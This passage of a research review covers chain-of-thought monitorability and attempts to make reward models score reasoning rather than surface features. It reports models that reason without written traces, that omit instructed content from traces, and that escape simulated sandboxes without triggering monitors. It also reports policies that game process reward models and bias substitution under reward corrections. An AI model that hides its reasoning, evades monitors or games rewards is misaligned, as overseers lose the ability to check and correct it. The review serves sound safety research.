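Studies of frontier models mostly measure monitorability, which only partly overlaps with checkability. A trace that reads "I'll just return the value the test expects" is easy to monitor but contains no solution to check. A model can also produce a flawless, easily checked proof without revealing in its trace that it copied the proof from a file it was not supposed to open.

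The evidence was fairly reassuring as of December 2025, when *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reported that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale used then, and that longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

Evidence from a year later suggests the opposite. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by The Stack, OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Shorter traces alone don't explain the drop, because Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected,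 according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. An independent test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that Astra can complete tasks of 15 to 40 minutes half the time without written reasoning, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. It gives AISI's mathematics estimate as 30 minutes, not 40. Both figures are far above the 7 minutes that the same researchers had expected models to pass by 2028.

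AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. It saw only the model's actions, so the result doesn't show whether the model's written reasoning had become harder to read.

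### Reward or pretraining?

Successive frontier models differ in pretraining data, architecture, size and rewards, so comparing finished models can't show which of these affects how easily their reasoning can be checked. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separates some of these factors. It uses two indirect measures, a model's ability to solve problems without a written trace and its ability to control what a trace contains.

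The ability to work without a trace depends mainly on pretraining and architecture in this study. It improves as the perplexity of the base model, the network before any reinforcement learning, falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token)

Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between low perplexity and reasoning without a written trace. Developers can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so later rewards can't have caused a low perplexity measured then. But developers with better base models may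 also train them longer on rewards, so the correlation alone doesn't rule out that both low perplexity and training on rewards contribute to reasoning without a written trace.

Architecture may have contributed to Astra's jump. The same post cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Looping gives a model more computation for each token it writes, so it can take more reasoning steps without writing them down.

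Rewards appear to matter more for a model's control over its reasoning trace. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. But it had earlier reported, in March 2026, that control increased somewhat with model size and fell quickly with more training after pretraining. These findings can both be true if the effect depends on the kind of reward or data, but they rule out the idea that more reinforcement learning always gives a model more control.

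Developers can also miss a change because nobody has measured it yet. Vincent Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any current model, but that the benchmark for this ability didn't exist when Google released the model. Redwood describes two more ways that training can change traces without a grader reading them. A model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its habits, and a reward that applies only to the final response can also change the trace, because the same network writes both.

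On this evidence, pretraining and architecture explain the growth in unwritten reasoning better than rewards and model-generated data do, though the latter two can affect how freely a model edits what it writes. The evidence doesn't show that PRMs in particular are responsible for either, because the frontier studies don't isolate the effect of a learned score for reasoning steps.

The two causes may also reinforce each other. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, final-answer rewards left traces uninformative on tasks the model could learn without them. Better pretraining should increase the number of such tasks, so the same reward could leave more of a stronger model's traces uninformative. Researchers could test this by giving base models of different strength the same final-answer training and comparing the changes in CIR, SR and readers' ability to find errors. So far, Yu and colleagues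 have measured CIR and SR in models of up to 7 billion parameters, much smaller than those in which OpenAI and AISI found monitorability falling.

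## Can reward models be made to score the reasoning itself?

Researchers have tried to repair reward models by subtracting known biases from the score, changing the training data or objective, and making the model write out its check of the reasoning. Most test whether the repaired model agrees more closely with the labels on ordinary traces. Best-of-N and beam search are harder tests because they favour whatever the reward model overrates. Training a policy on the score is the hardest test. When Tiwari and colleagues trained policies on PRM scores alone, the rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

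### Subtracting a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct finished reward models without retraining them. To find the direction for length, they feed the model pairs of correct answers to the same question, one long and one short. They average the final-layer activations for each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. With p for this direction and h for the activations of a new response, the corrected activations are

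h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

With α = 1, the correction removes the entire component along p. In many reward models the score is a weighted sum of these activations, with weights w, so the correction changes the score by −α × (p · h) × (w · p). The factor w · p is fixed once the direction is chosen. If the model penalised long answers in the examples, the correction raises the score of every response that the model represents as long, on any data.

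The table gives results for five outcome reward models on grade-school problems, before and after the correction. The middle columns show how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The last column shows its accuracy when it picked one of 64 answers.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
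| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 65.8 → 65.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 68.3 → 68.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, gave higher scores to long answers. The four newer models gave them lower scores, probably because their developers had trained them not to reward length. The correction closed most of the gap for every model except the Llama-based Skywork model. But with its length bias removed, DeBERTa ranked the mathematics answers slightly worse than chance.

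Average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain comes from DeBERTa. The other four averaged 69.4% both before and after.

On new data, the correction could make scores depend more on length. For the AllenAI model on RewardBench 2, a general test, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The model had penalised length on the grade-school problems, so the correction raised the scores of long responses. Because the sign of w · p is fixed, it also raised them on RewardBench 2, where long responses already scored higher.

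Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as repairing an overcorrection, and note that they never aimed for a correlation of zero. Longer responses may well be better in that test. Other results for the same model are less favourable. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, which is within the five-point margin that the paper treats as harmless. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the team fitted a new direction to similar prompts, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt moved from −0.061 to −0.011. But after an adjustment for length, the corrected model's choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original model's.

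The same method reduced a bias against hedging. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. The right amount to subtract, α, depends on the model, and finding it takes labelled answers. In a test of whether the models preferred high stated confidence on correct answers, α = 1 raised the relevant correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.271 to 0.102 for the AllenAI model.

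The correction did not reduce the model's tendency to agree with the user. On multiple-choice versions of the grade-school problems, the AllenAI model sided with a user's wrong answer 75.6% of the time when it would otherwise have been right. Removing the direction for agreement raised this to 88.7%. It also reduced how often the model accepted a user's correct answer when it would otherwise have been wrong, from 96.3% to 27.6%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information. They did not train a policy on any of the corrected scores.

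### Averaging over suspicious features

Song and colleagues apply a related correction to PRMs, using the sparse autoencoder features that they found to be more or less active on wrong steps with high scores. Their method, causal reward adjustment, computes what the PRM would have scored at each typical value z of a feature, and weights the results by how common each value is:

adjusted score = Σ P(z) × score(step with the feature set to z), summed over z

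Suppose a feature is active in 20% of steps, and a step scores 0.9 with the feature on and 0.6 with it off. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, whether or not the feature was active in the original step. A wrong step that scored 0.9 because of a stock phrase loses 0.24. But if the feature responds to correct algebra, a correct step also loses 0.24.

The adjusted scores guided beam search with two PRMs and three policies. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. It rose in all 12 combinations of PRM, policy and problem set. This is better evidence than a higher correlation with labels, since beam search selects steps with high scores. The control with random features measures changes in step scores, so it can't show how much of the accuracy gain came from the chosen features rather than from passing activations through the autoencoder.

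The theory behind the method also assumes a stronger style bias than the results suggest. It derives reward hacking from training labels that depend almost entirely on style, which would make the PRM little more than a style detector. Such a PRM could hardly have guided the search to 78% on MATH before any adjustment.

The list of features is fixed before the search begins. Over many updates, a policy trained on the adjusted score could learn wording that raises the score through features not on the list. Song and colleagues do not report training a policy this way.

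### Bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with removing one bias at a time. A policy under training moves towards whatever still raises its reward, and features of text tend to occur together. They call the result reward bias substitution.

A simple case shows how it works. Suppose that the length and confidence of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution, each scaled to a variance of 1, with correlation c. The reward is a × length + b × confidence, and training includes a penalty of strength β for straying from the original policy. The best policy then shifts its averages by

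change in length = (a + c × b) / β

change in confidence = (b + c × a) / β

Let a, b and β all be 1. Hedging takes extra words, so let c be −0.5. Training then raises both length and confidence by 0.5. Setting a to 0 removes the reward for length. Length then falls by 0.5, as intended, but confidence rises by 1 instead of 0.5. Confidence rises more even though its own reward hasn't changed, because the reward for length had been limiting the increase.

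With c = 0, confidence would have risen by 1 in both cases, and the correction would have had no side effect. The correlation c is a property of the policy, so scoring a fixed set of test responses can't show which case applies. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing four policies for which one correction gives identical results on the test data, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. Training then produces a clean success for one policy, a success with a side effect for another, a substitution for the third and an overcorrection for the fourth. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

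As a practical test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The table compares four runs without the penalty to four runs with the strongest penalty.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
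| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same.

The evidence that pressure moved to confidence is weaker than the evidence of harm. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. A policy trained to be brief may leave out the working or detail that leads to a right answer, which would be an overcorrection in the paper's own terms. Some substitution is still plausible, because Fein and colleagues found that the Skywork model gives hedged answers lower scores. But such links between traits don't always affect training. In a separate set of 14,375 replies, those that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter, which suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery. The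 training runs showed no significant change in flattery.

A test can miss a problem even when no policy is trained, as happened with an older length correction. The correction fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. With one model, best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points.

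Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward-model bias and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend testing a correction under best-of-N or training, using at least two policies of different origin, and tracking length, confidence and flattery together. Even then, the policy could shift to an unmeasured feature. All of their training runs used chat responses. Substitution is also an open question for PRM length corrections such as CoLD, which was evaluated for accuracy and length after training but not for other features.

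### A model that writes errors for the PRM to catch

A developer can train a second model to find a reward model's biases instead of listing them in advance. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy, the generator, rewrites a correct step from a reference solution. The other, the process reward model (PRM), judges whether the rewritten step is correct.

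| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's training steps come from the reference solutions and half from current and earlier generators, so that it still detects old errors. In a dice problem, the generator first miscounts the odd faces and later takes a plain average of probabilities where the problem needs a weighted one.

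An automatic check decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its meaning, its nouns and numbers, and its order of operations with those of the reference step. A valid step that uses a different approach could fail this check. The generator would then earn a reward even though the step is correct, and the PRM would learn to reject it. The PRM agreed with human labels from PRM800K more closely than the alternatives did, so this probably doesn't happen often enough to ruin the training.

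One example that the paper presents as a success may show the PRM rejecting a valid step. A solution cancels a common factor in a fraction whose top and bottom both approach zero as x approaches 1, and reaches the right answer. The PRM flags the cancellation as division by zero. But the fraction has no value at x = 1, so a question with a right answer must be asking for the limit, and cancelling the factor is a standard way to find it.

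The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on tree-search data, when the new PRM guided four larger models through problems step by step. But the paper's individual scores give a gain of 2.3 points. None of the gain comes from MATH500, the test set closest to the training data, where the new PRM was level with ReST-MCTS or up to 1.8 points behind. It did best on unfamiliar problems, as one would hope of a PRM trained on more kinds of error. However, without two measures that stabilise the game, accuracy with one of the models fell by about seven points, to below the level of ReST-MCTS.

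Juneja and colleagues also trained a policy, Gemma-3-12B, on the scores. The table gives accuracy in percent. JEEBench contains questions based on Indian engineering entrance exams.

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Right final answer | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| ReST-MCTS PRM | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

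The repaired PRM worked in this run, but the ordinary PRM also improved the policy, and by more than the reward for right answers did. This training therefore didn't optimize hard enough to make even the ordinary PRM fail. The table shows that the repaired PRM gives better guidance, but not that it resists reward hacking. Testing that would require training for longer, until the ordinary PRM's reward rose without the policy becoming more accurate, and checking whether the repaired PRM's reward still tracked accuracy.

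The game also covers only some of the failures seen in policy training. The generator corrupts only one step at a time, so it never produces a trace that starts correctly and then stops, or one that solves a different problem. Prover-verifier training covers more failures because its sneaky role writes whole solutions. Even within single steps, the PRM still missed errors where a theorem was applied without its conditions being met, such as using the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to write such errors.

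### Tying each step to the outcome

*Linking Process to Outcome* keeps ordinary training data and changes what the score means. Its conditional reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the one that ruins the trace, given that no earlier step has. A trace counts as ruined once it can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that it is still sound after step t, and the reward for the step, are

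S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

reward(t) = log(1 − h(t))

If h is 0.02, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05 over four steps, the rewards are −0.02, −0.11, −0.69 and −0.05, so step 3 gets most of the penalty. The rewards add up to −0.87, the logarithm of the final S, 0.42. Their sum is always the logarithm of the predicted chance of a right answer.

The objective is close to existing methods. For a right answer, training raises the final S. For a wrong one, it lowers the final S and raises the probability that the trace went wrong at the labelled step z, which is h(z) × S(z − 1). Written as logarithms, the terms for right answers and for step z are the usual loss for a PRM that learns from first errors, and multiplying the step scores is the product rule that Lightman and colleagues used. The remaining term, which lowers the final S for wrong answers, is mostly redundant, since a trace that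 went wrong at step z can't also be sound at the end.

The link to the outcome helps little without the step labels. Without the labels for the first fatal step, best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.0% with 8 samples to 38.2% with 128, below a majority vote. With all the labels, it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

The more important test is training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics policy. PURE, the method that uses the minimum step score, is run here without known answers. The last column is the average over six benchmarks.

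| Reward | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| Verifiable reward | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| Conditional reward | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Conditional and verifiable | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

Much of the lead that conditional rewards have over verifiable rewards comes from small benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the lead is four problems out of 30. On the three largest benchmarks, it averages 1.4 points.

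During training with the ordinary PRM, the reward climbed quickly while the policy filled its answers with repeated text and lost accuracy. With the conditional reward, accuracy kept improving. Both reward models learned from the same data, so the comparison directly shows that changing a PRM can prevent this failure.

Part of the difference may come from the reward formula. An ordinary PRM's scores are positive, so if training adds them up, repeating a harmless step raises the total each time. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so no extra step can raise the total. Taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores too would show how much of the stability this explains. A weakness of the formula is that a reply that stops at once adds up very few negative terms, so it scores badly only if h is high on its last step.

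The paper also appeals to a theorem that adding certain step rewards to an original reward doesn't change which policy is best. Without verifiable rewards there is no original reward, so the policy maximises the reward model's estimate of success, including its errors.

A trace counts as ruined only if it can't reach the right answer, so that estimate doesn't score the reasoning itself. The ideal conditional model would sensibly accept a repaired mistake, but it would also give full marks to a trace that adds the wrong quantity and happens to get the right total.

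### Making the verifier write out its check

A generative verifier could do better because it can redo a calculation before giving a verdict. The best ones in 2026 are far ahead of conventional PRMs on Hard2Verify, but they are also much larger models with longer training, so it's unclear how much of their lead comes from writing out their checks.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of written reasons by training versions of one verifier with and without them. The verifier checks answers to questions that come with supporting documents. For each sentence of an answer, it first judges whether the sentence matches the documents, then writes a short argument, then judges whether the sentence is true. The two judgements can differ. For example, if a document says *1984* was published in 1949, the claim that Orwell wrote it in 1949 seems to match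 but is false, because he wrote it in 1948.

| Verifier | F1 on incorrect sentences | Finds the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 25.6 | 32.2% |
| PRM | 31.9 | 34.8% |
| Both judgements, no written argument | 32.4 | 34.8% |
| Both judgements and written argument | 33.8 | 36.4% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 34.5 | 36.9% |

The written argument raised F1 by 1.4 points, but every version missed or misjudged most of the false sentences. Reinforcement learning helped only after the team changed its reward. About 87% of the answers in the data were correct, so a verifier could earn most of the reward by approving everything. When the team rewarded only correct verdicts, F1 on false sentences fell. Adding a reward for catching false sentences and a penalty for missing them reversed the drop. The same imbalance could contribute to the lenience of other verifiers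 if their training data is also mostly correct steps.

Ma and colleagues then trained a policy on the verifier's judgements and report gains of up to 30.3% in correctness and 35% in usefulness. A second reward model scored usefulness, which checking single sentences doesn't measure, since every sentence in a short, trivial answer can be true.

In mathematics, a verifier's written check has not been enough on its own during training. Rahman and colleagues also needed a fixed rule outside the verifier to stop their policy from solving an easier problem than the one it was given.

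It is still unclear how far the written reasons determine the verdict. Zhou and colleagues found critiques that merely repeated a faulty calculation, so the reasons matched the verdict although nothing had been checked. *AdvancedMathBench* reports the reverse problem, right verdicts given for wrong reasons. The small gain in Ma and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the version without arguments was trained separately and may have learned another way to reach the same verdicts.

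An experimenter could test the link by editing critiques. Take one that correctly finds an error, replace only the sentence that names it with a claim that the step is sound, and have the verifier give its verdict again:

effect = P("correct" | edited critique) − P("correct" | original critique)

An effect near zero would mean that the verdict doesn't depend on the stated reason. A large effect would show that it does, but mathematicians would still have to check whether the named step is wrong. Repeating both measurements on a policy's traces from before and after it trains on the verifier would show whether the policy had learned to avoid errors or to write solutions that the verifier critiques favourably.
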